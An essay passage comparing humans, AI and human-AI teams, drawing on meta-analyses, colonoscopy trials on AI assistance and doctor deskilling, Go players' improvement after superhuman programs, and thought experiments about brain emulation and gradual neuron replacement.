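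The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also used the same design for identifying birds in photographs:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
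| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why people improved one result and worsened the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, teams do best before machines overtake unaided people, and the advice to work together becomes less reliable once people need it to keep up with machines.

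The results also differed significantly by type of task. The combination lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the job between people and AI in advance, so the poor average mostly reflects one way of working together.

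Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

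Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI working alone, so the other 91% could not establish whether the person was still needed. Even when a machine needs a partner, that partner can be another machine, as with the paired forecasting bots on Metaculus.

Machines can't do some jobs alone. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), a Danish trial with 795 patients, found adenomas in 59.1% of those examined with AI and 46.6% of those examined without it. The gain was clear among experts but not among less experienced doctors.

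*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Norway. AI helped inexperienced doctors find more growths but made no clear difference to experienced ones. Neither trial could compare the doctor with the AI alone, because the AI can't steer the camera. People are still needed for now partly for that reason, so their role doesn't show that they are better than the AI at recognising growths.

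### Learning from superhuman programs

Machines can also change how well people perform on their own. Go provides the best evidence, because programs have surpassed every human player and records of older games let researchers compare human play across decades. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) proposes using a superhuman program to evaluate human moves by comparing them with its own. The program has to be superhuman because one no better than the players might not detect improvements in their play.

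Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, applied this idea to 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, and they made more moves that nobody had tried before. The improvement was still sharp when the researchers left out every human move that matched the program's best move, which suggests that the players had not just memorised the programs' choices. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

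*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies. In one, the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players gained much more than older ones. The other study compared players who could use such programs with players in the South Korean army, who couldn't. The soldiers didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the others' gains, although army life might have interfered with training in other ways.

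People still trail far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. (Researchers could measure the program's rating only against other programs, so this is a rough figure.)

How much further people can improve depends on why the machine is better. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for ideas that a program uses and people don't know, with the aim of teaching them to people. Its example is a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. People can learn such an idea, but they can't learn to examine thousands of positions a second, so teaching should close only the part of the gap that comes from knowledge.

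Learning from machines is also unlikely to stop them from overtaking humans in the first place. In Go, human players improved this way after machines had already surpassed the best of them.

### Losing skill

Reliance on machines could also lower unaided human performance, so a machine could overtake people without improving. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

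The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive when it is off.

The study also shows that comparing people with and without a machine can be misleading. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, so AI seemed to help. But they had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI. How much a machine appears to add depends on whether researchers compare its users with people who have never relied on it or with the same people when it is switched off.

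However, the fall may not have been a loss of skill. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The number of examinations nearly doubled, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more people from waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

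*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial is a useful test because it measured doctors' performance before, during and after their use of AI. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the trial measured the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

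| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in the inexperienced group. The experienced group showed no significant change either. Perhaps the Polish doctors were relying on AI that they still used on other days, and would have recovered once it was gone. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

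Trainees may even benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. The Go players who improved were also studying the programs' moves between games, whereas the Polish doctors had AI helping them while they worked. That difference may explain why one group improved and the other seems to have got worse, but nobody has tested this directly.

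### Brain emulation and full merging

So far we have been able to test the person and the machine separately. Brain emulation would make this harder. Chalmers expects scientists to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for a body and surroundings. He admits that these estimates are not science, and mentions a report that describes emulation as possible within decades.

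The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objects that neurons aren't fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. An emulation would therefore have to copy both the present state of neurons and the rules by which they change. That makes emulation harder, but not necessarily impossible.

Suppose scientists copy a mathematician called Ana and run the copy a thousand times as fast as her brain. It would soon prove far more theorems than she does. We could say that a machine has overtaken Ana or, if the copy is Ana, that a human has become faster. Under Chalmers's definitions, the copy is a machine because its thinking isn't biological. But whatever we call it, the copy has overtaken everyone with a biological brain, including the original Ana if she is still alive.

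Kurzweil avoids the choice by treating people and their technology as one civilisation. He argues that machine intelligence derives from human intelligence, so its growth is the next step in our own evolution. If everything machines achieve counts as a human achievement, then by definition machines can't overtake humans. This offers no comfort to someone who is afraid of being left behind, because it would be true even if machines outperformed every living person at everything.

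Gradual replacement is the hardest case. Suppose surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, and then speed up the parts. She is human before the first operation, and no single replacement seems enough to turn her into a machine. Afterward, we can't test the human part alone, because no separate human part remains. We can still measure how far she outperforms people with biological brains, but we can't determine by measurement whether her lead shows that humans or machines are ahead.
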